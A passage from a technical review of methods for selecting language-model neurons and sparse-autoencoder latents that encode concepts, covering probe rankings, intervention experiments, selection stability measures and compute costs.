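| Linear probe ahead | The linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own ranking | Russian animacy, layer 2 |

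Almost half of the combinations followed the standard pattern. The number of patterns is partly a choice, because Antverg and Belinkov set their clustering algorithm to find three groups. But the last two rows show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. In the Hindi example, someone comparing only the final accuracies could conclude that a list with the least useful neurons first was better than the elastic-net ranking.

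The rankings were sound in a basic sense, since over all combinations, each probe did significantly better with a ranking in its normal order than with the random ranking, and better with the random ranking than with a reversed one.

The Gaussian probe usually classified better on small sets of neurons. With ten neurons, it was significantly more accurate than the linear probe on six of the seven rankings. Part of this advantage came from memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity in every combination and with every ranking. Most part-of-speech combinations fell into the second pattern. Antverg and Belinkov point out that many part-of-speech labels cover small closed groups of words, such as pronouns, which a probe can memorise.

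The Gaussian probe may memorise more because it has more parameters. For 50 neurons, it fits 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for each label value, while the linear probe fits 50 weights and a constant. In the third pattern, the extra parameters didn't help, because few or none of the informative neurons were close to Gaussian. The Gaussian probe's accuracy stopped improving or fell as it received more neurons, and was sometimes lower than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label value.

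### Small sets and large sets

The linear probe gives the cleaner comparison of the two probe-based rankings. On small sets of neurons, it was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the elastic-net ranking, even though the elastic-net ranking comes from the linear probe's own weights. The elastic-net ranking overtook the Gaussian one as the sets grew. Probeless performed reasonably well but was usually behind both.

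Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons. Greedy selection is more likely to miss the best set of neurons as k grows, and the Gaussian method can miss informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian.

The running example has the same crossover. The Gaussian ranking puts the best single neuron, B, first, but an elastic net with a small penalty finds the best pair, D and E. On the Pythia models too, L1 weights did better relative to the other methods as the sets of neurons grew.

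A ranking can still reflect the probe that produced it, even after the probes are swapped. Antverg and Belinkov treat memorisation as a property of the classifier, not of the ranking. But the Gaussian method chooses each neuron by how much it improves the Gaussian classifier's predictions on held-out words. If many of those words also occur in the training data, the method may prefer neurons that help the classifier recognise individual words.

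### How much the rankings overlap

In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Probeless's top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 neurons in common. Two random sets of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13 on average (100²/768). The elastic-net ranking was less consistent across languages, and the Gaussian ranking showed barely more overlap than chance.

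A multilingual model could plausibly have a shared set of neurons for number, but the way Probeless ranks neurons would also produce some overlap. It uses the raw difference between class averages, so a neuron with unusually large activations tends to rank high for any language and any attribute. In XLM-R, the overlap was at least at chance level for every pair of combinations, including pairs with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes. Differences in scale could also explain the overlap, and repeating the analysis on standardised activations would help distinguish between these explanations.

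In all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the three rankings shared more of their top 100 neurons than expected by chance. Three random sets of 100 would share 1.7 neurons on average. The elastic net and Probeless usually had the most neurons in common.

### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

A neuron can carry information that the rest of the model doesn't use. To find out which ranking selects neurons that BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k neurons in one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and checked which word the model predicted. They didn't mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce the word it had been given. The experiments needed software that could analyse the predicted words, so they covered only number and tense in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French.

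Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most combinations, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, caused no additional errors. When errors appeared, BERT mostly predicted common words such as "and". After 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The three rankings gave similar results, and in some cases a reversed ranking did better than the normal one.

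Redundancy is one likely reason. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports that replacing 53 to 92 L1-selected neurons with their average values did little to a classifier that used all 9,216 neurons, because thousands of correlated neurons compensated. Copying in values from a text of the other class was far more effective, flipping predictions for human-written text 10 to 16 times as often as the same change to random neurons. That experiment measured a probe's output, not BERT's own predictions, but the contrast is similar. Removing evidence for "past" from a few neurons doesn't give the model any evidence for "present".

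The second intervention supplies such evidence. To change a word's attribute from value z to value z′, Antverg and Belinkov shift each selected neuron along the difference between the class averages:

hⱼ ← hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)).

The coefficient αⱼ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero for the last. They chose 8 on development data because smaller values changed too few words and larger ones caused too many unrelated errors. In the running example, a coefficient of 8 would move neuron B by 12 of its within-class standard deviations, which is a large step.

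A shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different attribute value. For tense, "makes" should become "made", while "make" and "prepared" count as failures. Antverg and Belinkov give two more examples in *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the study: "using" becomes "used", and "think" becomes "thought". The success rate is the share of all predictions that change in this way. It rises with k and then levels off, and the study reports the rate and the number of neurons where it levels off.

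For Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT, Probeless reached a rate of 0.37 with 50 neurons. The elastic-net ranking reached 0.29 with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 0.25 with 80. Zeroing the 50 Probeless neurons changed no word's gender and caused errors on 1% of words.

The published results cover 24 combinations for each group of models. Their averages are as follows, with the average number of neurons in brackets:

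| Model | Elastic net | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.21 (93) | 0.16 (91) | 0.25 (59) |
| XLM-R | 0.20 (79) | 0.09 (90) | 0.20 (51) |
| Single-language models | 0.36 (51) | 0.32 (53) | 0.36 (33) |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of the 24 combinations. In XLM-R, Probeless won in 13 combinations and the elastic net in 8, with 3 ties, but Probeless did so badly on French tense that their averages are almost equal. Antverg and Belinkov call the XLM-R result roughly a draw, and they added the single-language models to break the tie. The more consistent advantage of Probeless is that it needs fewer neurons.

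Probeless also caused more of the other kinds of errors. In the Spanish gender example, 49% of predictions were wrong after the shift, and only 37% were wrong in the intended way. The neurons it selects appear to affect the model's output through more than the target attribute.

### Whether the shift favours Probeless

Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between class averages, and the intervention moves each neuron by that same gap times a coefficient. With two label values, the Probeless ranking gives the largest coefficients to the neurons with the largest gaps, so no other ranking can move the activation vector further with k neurons.

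The running example shows how this could distort the comparison. With a coefficient of 8, the shift moves A by 24, B by 12 and D by 8. If the later layers responded equally to a unit change in any neuron, A would have twice the effect of B and three times that of D, although A is the least informative of the five. The reversed Probeless ranking was also bound to fail, because it starts with neurons whose averages barely differ, so the shift barely moves them.

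However, a large gap is a legitimate reason for a neuron to matter. If the model responds to neuron j with strength vⱼ, the attribute's average effect through that neuron is vⱼ times the gap, even without an intervention. If a neuron's average activation hardly differs between past and present, that average gives later layers little information about tense.

The results for English tense also count against a purely mechanical explanation based on the size of the shift. Tense has two values, past and present, so Probeless produces the largest possible shift. Yet the elastic-net ranking had a higher success rate in all nine tests, which covered three layers each of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and an English BERT.

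Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) put the same shift to practical use in a follow-up study, *IDANI*. They fine-tuned BERT on one kind of text, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as DVD reviews. Before classification, they shifted the test activations towards the average of the training texts, using neurons ranked by how well they distinguish the two kinds of text.

With a coefficient of 8 and 50 neurons, Probeless and the elastic-net ranking both improved performance by an average of 0.25 points over 52 pairs of text types. When Antverg and colleagues used the test results to choose the best coefficient and number of neurons for each pair, Probeless gained 1.77 points and the elastic-net ranking gained 0.93, with Probeless ahead in 47 pairs. The elastic-net ranking did worse even though its coefficient could be as high as 10, which could partly make up for smaller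 gaps. Probeless's advantage depended on choosing settings by test results, which isn't possible in practice.

A fairer comparison would move the activation vector by the same total distance for every ranking, or copy in the selected neurons' values from a real word of the other class. Neither study did this. Their results support Probeless as a way to choose neurons for this intervention, but are weaker evidence that it finds the neurons BERT uses most.

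### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a layer encodes overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it. Their main evidence is that the Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets for probing but the lowest average success rates for intervention. But the intervention may understate what the Gaussian ranking found, because that ranking can select neurons whose variance or correlations differ between the classes, and a shift along the averages leaves those differences unchanged.

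Other tests of whether a model uses an attribute don't rely on a ranking of neurons. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) repeatedly trains linear classifiers and projects their directions out of the activations until no linear probe can predict the attribute, then checks whether the model can still do a task that requires it. This addresses the redundancy that makes zeroing a few neurons ineffective, but it doesn't identify particular neurons.

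Recent experiments on sparse-autoencoder features support the distinction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights, and by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

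Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The first group had an advantage because its selection used the model's sensitivity. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing features selected by combining probe alignment with how active each feature was flipped 17.6%, almost three times as many as selecting by alignment alone. A feature with a large weight has little effect if it is rarely active. This is also a reason to expect rankings based only on probe weights to miss some of the neurons a model uses.

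*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, removing features that mattered only to the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing those that mattered only to the output always did. The second group was about twice as large on average, but size alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

Choosing features by their effect on the output can also help with steering, changing activations to push a model's text towards a concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified one feature at a time on a neutral prompt and measured whether the words associated with it became more likely. Features that passed this test rarely responded to those words in the input. Keeping only features that scored high on the test raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470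 at layer 31.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the class-average gap is still a common way to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested such statistical scores across several tasks and steering methods and found that simply taking the top k features was not the best choice.

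## Whether the same neurons are chosen again from new data

A selection method is stable if it chooses mostly the same neurons when run again on a new sample of labelled examples. Researchers seldom have many new samples, so they usually resample the dataset they have, for example by drawing random halves of it, and compare the neurons chosen each time.

### Measuring the agreement between sets

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which is the intersection over union of the two sets. For the sets {A, B} and {A, C} it is 1/3. But random sets also overlap, and large ones overlap more than small ones. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, therefore subtracts the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of k neurons out of d share k²/d on average, so if two chosen sets share r neurons, the index is

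(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d).

Identical sets score 1, and random sets average 0. With five neurons to choose from, {A, B} and {A, C} share one neuron, while two random pairs share 0.8 on average, so the index is (1 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.8), or 0.17. For more than two sets, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs.

This index requires sets of equal size, which the lasso doesn't provide. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures and found that none had all five of the properties they wanted. Their own measure depends on how often each neuron appears. If neuron j is in a share pⱼ of M chosen sets, the sample variance of its selection is

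sⱼ² = (M / (M − 1)) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

which is zero for a neuron that is always or never chosen. With k̄ as the average set size,

stability = 1 − [ (1/d) Σⱼ sⱼ² ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ].

The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce.

Suppose a method chooses from five neurons and selects {A, B} on four resamples and {A, C} on a fifth. B and C each have a variance of 1.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the other three neurons have a variance of 0, so the average is 0.08. Dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a stability of 0.67. Kuncheva's index gives the same value, as it always does when the sets are equally large.

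Nogueira and colleagues judge stability on a scale borrowed from research on agreement between human raters, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. They also derive an approximate confidence interval. For these five resamples, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to the maximum of 1, so the true stability could be anywhere from poor to excellent. The same four-to-one split over 100 resamples would give a stability of 0.73 and an interval from 0.65 to 0.81.

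### Why correlated neurons trade places

In the running example, B has a slightly larger mean difference than C, at 1.5 against 1.4. A small sample can reverse their order. Within each class, the difference between their activations, B − C, has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. With n examples per class, its average in one class has a variance of 0.2/n, and the gap between its two class averages has a variance of 0.4/n. The true gap is 0.1, so the order flips with probability

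Φ(−0.1 / √(0.4/n)).

This is 21% with 25 examples per class and 6% with 100. Two research groups that each drew their own sample of 25 examples per class would disagree about the order 34% of the time.

The disagreement reduces accuracy only slightly. If the raw mean-difference ranking selects A and C instead of A and B, the best accuracy falls from 79.9% to 78.6%.

The correlation between B and C makes their order more reliable, because most of the noise affects both and cancels out when they are compared. If they fluctuated independently, the order would flip in 40% of samples of 25 per class, but both would then be useful, and a method that selected both would give the same result in either order. Because B and C are redundant, a method that avoids redundancy keeps only one, so a tiny difference between them decides which neuron appears in the results.

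Correlation also makes the weights noisy. Even if we know the covariance matrix exactly, C's weight in an unpenalised probe has a sampling variance of 2/(n(1 − 0.9²)), where n is the number of examples per class. This is about five times the variance without correlation. With 25 examples per class, the weight's true value is 0.26 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.65, so the estimate is negative in about a third of samples.

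More data cannot settle an exact tie. In the earlier example with three near-copies, P1 to P3, and two weaker neurons, Q1 and Q2, forward selection picks one P and one Q. There are six such pairs, and a probe on any of them can reach the same 86.8% accuracy. Forward selection therefore picks the same pair from two large independent samples only one time in six, and Kuncheva's index has an expected value of 0.03, barely above chance.

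Some stability measures count similar variables as partial matches. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several of these on every possible pair of subsets of seven features. All differed strongly from the unadjusted measure, which ignores similarity. A low unadjusted score can therefore mean either that a method selects neurons at random or that it repeatedly finds the same information in different neurons.

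### Keeping the neurons that recur

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn resampling into a selection method of its own:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run any selection method on that half, such as the lasso with its penalty set to return about q neurons.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every neuron that appears in at least a share π of the runs.

They recommend a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and find that the exact value matters little. Under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant neurons that the method keeps, E(V), satisfies

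E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p),

where p is the number of candidate neurons. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, with q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.19. Lowering π to 0.6 raises it to 0.76.

The proof of the bound uses pairs of halves that have no examples in common. Under the assumptions, a run on one half selects any irrelevant neuron with a probability of at most q/p. The two halves are independent, so the runs on both select it with a probability of at most (q/p)². A neuron that is selected in a share π of all runs must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and summing over at most p irrelevant neurons gives the bound.

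The first assumption, exchangeability, is that the method treats all irrelevant neurons alike, so swapping their labels would not change the probabilities. The second is that the method does no worse than random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the second quite harmless but admit that the first is stronger than one would wish. Neurons in language models probably violate exchangeability, because an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. In the earlier example where the lasso fails, it would select the irrelevant neuron on nearly every half of the data if there were enough data, and stability selection would keep that neuron.

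To deal with such cases, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso also multiplies each variable's penalty in each run by a random factor between 1 and 1/α, with α typically between 0.2 and 0.8. A variable that stands in for the true ones is then sometimes penalised too heavily to be selected. They prove that this method can exclude irrelevant variables even where the ordinary lasso fails to, although it may miss relevant ones with small weights.

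They tested both versions on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were unshuffled. With the randomised lasso, all six unshuffled genes were chosen before any shuffled one.

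*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) always uses both halves of each split, and proves that the original bound then holds for any number of splits, even one. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), they also derived bounds that need neither exchangeability nor the guarantee about random guessing. Shah and Samworth focus on how likely the method is to select each variable. This suits language models better than dividing neurons into relevant and irrelevant, since many neurons may carry a little information about a concept.

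Near-copies remain a problem because different runs select different copies. Every run selects one P neuron and one Q neuron, but averaged over many datasets, each P neuron would appear in a third of the runs and each Q neuron in half. With π = 0.9, the method would therefore often keep none of them. With π = 0.6, a neuron might pass because it happens to look slightly better in this particular dataset, and therefore in many of the dataset's random halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can instead count how often a run selects at least one member of a group. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) combines stability selection with clusters of correlated variables.

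### Grouping correlated neurons first

Clustering can find groups like these without labels. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, clustered all 9,984 neurons in BERT and the same number in XLNet by their activations on about 44,000 tokens of ordinary text. They defined the distance between two neurons as one minus the absolute value of their correlation, and merged groups whose average distance was below a threshold. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained probes for four word-labelling tasks and seven sentence-level tasks.

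With a distance threshold of 0.7, discarding 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's did not lower average accuracy. But a distance of 0.7 is a correlation of only 0.3, so neurons in the same group need not be nearly identical. The remaining neurons, about 1,500 in BERT and 800 in XLNet, are plenty for a probe, which may partly explain why accuracy did not fall.

The stricter threshold of 0.3 requires an average correlation of about 0.7. At that level, about 95% of the groups contained neurons from only one layer or from neighbouring layers. This is likely because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so much of a coordinate's value carries over to the next layer. Joining all layers into one vector, as several elastic-net studies do, is therefore likely to produce many near-copies among the candidate neurons.

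Dalvi and colleagues also clustered neurons before elastic-net ranking. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, they first kept only the embedding layer and the two layers above it, which left 2,304 neurons. Clustering and ranking reduced these to 300, which gave 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for all 9,984 neurons. They did not test whether clustering made the selection more repeatable. It plausibly would, because researchers can estimate correlations between neurons from unlimited unlabelled text and need labels only to choose among the clusters.

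However, clustering by absolute correlation can discard complementary neurons. D and E, the best pair in the running example, have a correlation of −0.6 within each class. If the concept occurs in 5% of tokens, their correlation over all tokens is −0.53, so their distance is 0.47. The looser threshold would group them and discard one. The stricter threshold would keep both and still merge B with C. Another safeguard is to merge a negatively correlated pair only if the concept shifts their averages in opposite directions, because they are redundant only in that case.

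### Measurements on language models

Few studies have measured stability on language models, and none appears to have compared the main selection methods on the same neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* has the most detailed test. For each of six text generators, it fitted an L1 probe 15 times on 7,500 texts, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. The fits selected an average of 58 to 85 of 9,216 neurons, depending on the generator. The average Jaccard index between fits was 0.67 to 0.76, which means that two fits share 80% to 86% of their neurons if they select equal numbers. Between 45 and 62 neurons appeared in at least 12 of the 15 fits, while 91 to 146 appeared at least once.

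These figures probably overstate how well the selection would repeat on new texts, because each fit used 80% of the same dataset. Any two training sets had 75% to 80% of their examples in common. If two samples share a fraction c of their examples, their averages have a correlation of c, and they put two exactly tied neurons in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

If two neurons are interchangeable, the same one would be chosen from two separate samples 50% of the time. For the training sets in the BERT study, the figure is 77% to 80%, so even a choice between interchangeable neurons would look fairly repeatable. The study's penalty and sample size were also chosen to maximise the lowest Jaccard index among the six generators.

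Agreement was much lower when the texts came from a different generator. The recurring neurons for two generators, in sets of 55 out of 9,216, had roughly eight in common. That is about 24 times the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.3 neurons on average. Part of the difference between the sets may come from the texts themselves, since different generators may leave different traces in what they write.

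Results are similar in research on hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues selected neurons separately on three question-answering datasets and found none common to all three selections, although the probes detected hallucinations. Their sets contained few neurons, which leaves little room for overlap. Changing only how activations are measured can also change the selection. *Readable but Not Controllable* compared neurons selected from raw activations with those selected from a version of the contribution ratio that Gao and colleagues used. In four comparisons, the two top-50 lists shared one, one, two and four neurons. Random sets of neurons still detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

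*NeST* (2026) used logistic probes to find neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. It reports more positive results, with stable selections across training seeds and across two collections of harmful prompts. It attributes the lower agreement across seeds to neurons that are redundant or close to the selection threshold. Changing the seed should not affect a penalised logistic probe that has fully converged on fixed data, because its loss has a single minimum. Differences between seeds therefore suggest that the examples also changed or that training stopped early.

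Other evidence comes from methods that don't use sparse probes. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched two protein language models for the components that detect repeated sequences, using five random seeds. Of the neurons found with at least one seed, 36% were found with at least four in the first model and 18% in the second. For attention heads, the figures were 83% and 82%. The study suggests that some neurons matter only for particular examples, and that keeping a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer adds to the variation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons in Pythia 6.9B with similar ones in OPT 6.7B. The set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the number of tokens rose from a thousand to a hundred million.

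With sparse autoencoders, the selection can change with the labelled data, and the features themselves can change if someone retrains the autoencoder. Neuron selection has only the first problem, because the model's weights fix the neurons.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) tested whether the same features are selected again in Gemma 2 2B by drawing its examples twice from the same pools. The two sets of selected features had a Jaccard index of 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering vectors built from those features were more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Sycophancy had the less stable features but the more stable vector because replacing a few features has little effect on an average over many.

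*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with different seeds. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The other features did not recur individually, but they lay in low-dimensional regions of the activation space that did recur. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that good overall performance doesn't guarantee that features will recur.

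### When an unstable choice matters

If the goal is prediction, instability usually does little harm. A probe on C is almost as accurate as one on B, and any loss will show up in held-out accuracy. In Kuncheva's experiments with forward selection on ten small datasets, combining several runs into one ranking tended to predict better than the best single run when the index was at least 0.5, and worse when it was lower. The pattern held in eight of the ten datasets, and she describes the experiments as exploratory.

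Whether the same neurons would be chosen again matters much more when a researcher names a neuron, for example by calling it the model's French neuron. Kuncheva warns that experts will try to explain why a particular subset is the most informative, and that showing them only one of several equally good subsets may mislead them. If another sample would have picked a near-copy of the named neuron, the claim applies to a group of neurons. Researchers could show this by publishing how often each neuron was selected, along with the neurons most correlated with it.

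Comparing the neurons chosen for different languages or models also requires knowing how much the choice varies from sample to sample. In the study of 43 languages, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons. This would be a strong similarity if two samples of the same language shared 25%, but a weak one if they shared 90%.

The choice of neurons also affects editing. A researcher who suppresses B leaves C active, but might have done the reverse with a different sample. The two edits may also have different side effects, because neurons that are nearly identical on one dataset can behave differently on another. Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing the selected neurons changed accuracy significantly more than suppressing random ones. They take this as evidence that the selected neurons collectively affect the model's answers, but not that they are the only neurons that encode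 hallucination.

A selection method can be highly stable and still choose a poor neuron. With 100 examples per class, the raw mean difference ranks A above B in more than 99% of samples, although A is the least accurate of the five neurons.

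## What each method costs on large models and on sparse autoencoder latents

Testing whether a selection is stable means repeating it on dozens of resamples, which is practical only if a single run takes little compute. The methods differ by orders of magnitude in the compute they need on a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add millions more candidates.

### How time and memory grow

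The computation needed to select neurons for one concept depends on the number of candidates d, the number of examples n and the number of selected neurons k. For methods that train probes, it also depends on the number of training passes over the examples, T, which can be in the hundreds. This table leaves out constant factors and assumes that k is much smaller than d.

| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
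|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, correlation, F | n·d | d |
| Mutual information | d·n·log n | n·d |
| L1 or elastic-net weights | T·n·d | n·d |
| Adaptive thresholding, halving the set each time | T·n·d | n·d |
| Matching pursuit | k·n·d + T·n·k² | n·d |
| Forward selection | T·n·d·k² | n·d |
| Backward elimination | T·n·d³ | n·d |
| Gaussian ranking | n·d² to fit, then n·d·k² to search | d² per class, plus n·d |
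| Latent-variable probe, Poisson sampling | T·n·d to train, then n·d·k to search | n·d |
| Optimal sparse probing | n·d for each cut, with up to one cut for every possible set | n·d, plus d per cut |

Adaptive thresholding takes only about twice as much compute as training one probe on all the neurons, because it halves the set of neurons at each step, and the halved sets together are about as large as the first set. The compute figure for the Gaussian search applies only if each step reuses the matrix calculations from the previous one.

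How a method's compute scales with d matters most when the method is applied to models larger than BERT. A layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 MLP neurons, about 21 times BERT's 768 coordinates, so compute rises 21-fold if it is proportional to d, 455-fold if proportional to d², and about 9,700-fold if proportional to d³. For a single concept in one such layer, backward elimination would require training about 134 million probes, most of them with thousands of inputs.

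### Storing activations or only their sums

Recording all 524,288 MLP neurons of Pythia 6.9B on 10,000 examples produces about 21 GB of data in 32-bit numbers, more than the model's own weights, which take about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers. Treating every token as an example would take 30 TB for the 14.4 million tokens in the language-identification texts that Gurnee and colleagues used. Averaging the activations over each passage reduces this to 28,084 vectors, which take 59 GB.

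Mean difference doesn't require storing activations, because a program can add each one to a running sum for its class as the model runs and then discard it. Two sums for every neuron in the model take about 4 MB per concept. The F-statistic also needs a sum of squares, which raises the total to about 6 MB. A single run of the model can update the sums for every concept labelled on the same text.

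A probe can also train without stored activations, but then the model has to process the text again on every pass. Running a transformer takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The Pythia study's datasets contain about 35.5 million tokens, counting only once the text that its three grammatical datasets share. At 100 trillion operations per second, Pythia 6.9B would take about 80 minutes to process them, and 100 passes would take almost six days.

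The Gaussian ranking stores a covariance matrix for each class. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, each matrix takes about 1.1 GB, so two classes and 32 layers take 69 GB per concept. One matrix for all 524,288 neurons would take 1.1 TB, which rules out joining all the layers into a single vector as the elastic-net studies of BERT did.

Small classes are also a problem. With the BERT study's prior and 16,384 neurons, the fitted variances for a class of 5,000 examples would be only about 13% of the variances in the data, which would make the classifier badly overconfident.

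### Projected times for 100 concepts

The runtimes from the Pythia comparison allow a rough projection for a larger study. Gurnee and colleagues do not specify what one runtime covers, so this projection assumes one fit, meaning one concept in one layer, after the initial filter. A study of 100 concepts in 32 layers would then take 3,200 fits.

| Method | All 32 layers | One layer per concept |
|---|---|---|
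| Mean difference | 16 minutes | – |
| L1 weights | 6.9 hours | 29 minutes |
| Mutual information | 29 hours | 69 minutes |
| Optimal sparse probing | 47 hours | 104 minutes |

The right-hand column includes 16 minutes for running mean difference on every layer. The slower method then runs only on the layer where mean difference did best. Choosing the layer requires held-out data separate from the final test data; otherwise, the reported score will be too high.

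The projection for optimal sparse probing (OSP) is the least certain. If each runtime covers only one value of k, searching for the best set at all eight values would take about 16 days instead of 47 hours. Ranking methods avoid most of this extra work because one ordering supplies the set for every k. The OSP fits are independent, however, so 32 processors could finish 47 hours of work in about an hour and a half.

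These times also depend on the initial filter. The time mutual information takes is proportional to the number of neurons, so running it on all 16,384 neurons per layer, instead of 1,024, would take about 19 days. At the speeds in the table, 100 resamples would take about a day with mean difference and more than six months with OSP, if the fits ran one after another.

### A cheap filter followed by a careful method

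Gurnee and colleagues' two-stage suggestion, a fast heuristic followed by an exact method, works with any slower method in the second stage:

1. Run the model once, keep running sums for each class, and rank every neuron.
2. For each concept, choose a layer and keep its m highest-ranked neurons.
3. Run the model again and store only those neurons' activations.
4. Select k of them with a slower method and refit a probe.

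Keeping only 1,024 neurons in each of the 32 layers reduces the activations from 21 GB to 1.3 GB and each layer's covariance matrix from 1.1 GB to 4 MB. Forward selection of eight neurons in one layer then takes 8,164 probes instead of 131,044.

The second stage cannot recover a neuron that the filter discarded. The filter will almost certainly discard neurons with little or no difference between their class averages, even useful ones like the earlier neuron that tracks B's noise. Increasing m doesn't solve this, because a neuron with no difference ranks near the bottom and passes only if the filter keeps almost every neuron.

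One remedy is to train the first probe, then calculate the matching-pursuit score of every neuron in the full layer. Each score is a sum over the examples, so one more run of the model can score all the neurons, including the discarded ones, without storing their activations. With B in the probe and activations standardised, the neuron that tracks B's noise has the highest score of the remaining neurons, about 1.5 times D's.

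The scores also test the filter as a whole. If the probe has no penalty and every neuron in the layer scores zero, the probe has the lowest training loss that any linear probe on that layer can reach, because the loss is convex. Real scores won't be exactly zero, but large scores among the discarded neurons would show that the filter removed something useful.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as candidates

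A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different set of candidates. It learns to reconstruct a model's activation vector x from a longer vector z in which most entries are zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f is ReLU or similar. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when active. The width of an autoencoder is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active at once. Ideally, each latent responds to a single recognisable concept, so a sparse probe would need fewer latents than neurons.

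The autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B have widths from 16,000 to 1 million for a single layer. One with 131,000 latents has an L0 of 114, meaning that an average of 114 latents are active per token. Storing every latent's value on 10,000 examples would take 5.2 GB, but storing only the active ones takes about 9 MB. Mean difference can be computed from the active values alone, but the Gaussian ranking would need about 69 GB for each class's covariance matrix. The Gaussian assumption also fits very poorly for a latent that is usually zero.

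Rarely active latents are hard to judge from a few examples. Suppose a latent is active on 20% of positive examples and never on negative ones. In a sample with ten positive examples, it is inactive on all ten about 11% of the time, and every filter then gives it a score of zero.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse probing as one of eight measures of autoencoder quality. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task. It averages each latent's activation over a text's tokens, selects the top one, two or five latents by mean difference, and trains a logistic regression on them. The main results use a single latent, because a one-to-one match between latents and concepts is the easiest to interpret.

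Karvonen and colleagues chose mean difference because it is simple and fast, and because the Pythia study found it comparable to more complex methods. That evidence comes from MLP neurons, though, and may not carry over to latents. The speed advantage is clearer. With 16,000 latents, their test takes about three minutes per autoencoder on a consumer graphics card, after 15 minutes of preparation that all the autoencoders share. At 53 seconds per task, OSP would add about half an hour per autoencoder, or more than 100 hours for the 200 autoencoders in the study.

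### Latents against raw activations on 113 datasets

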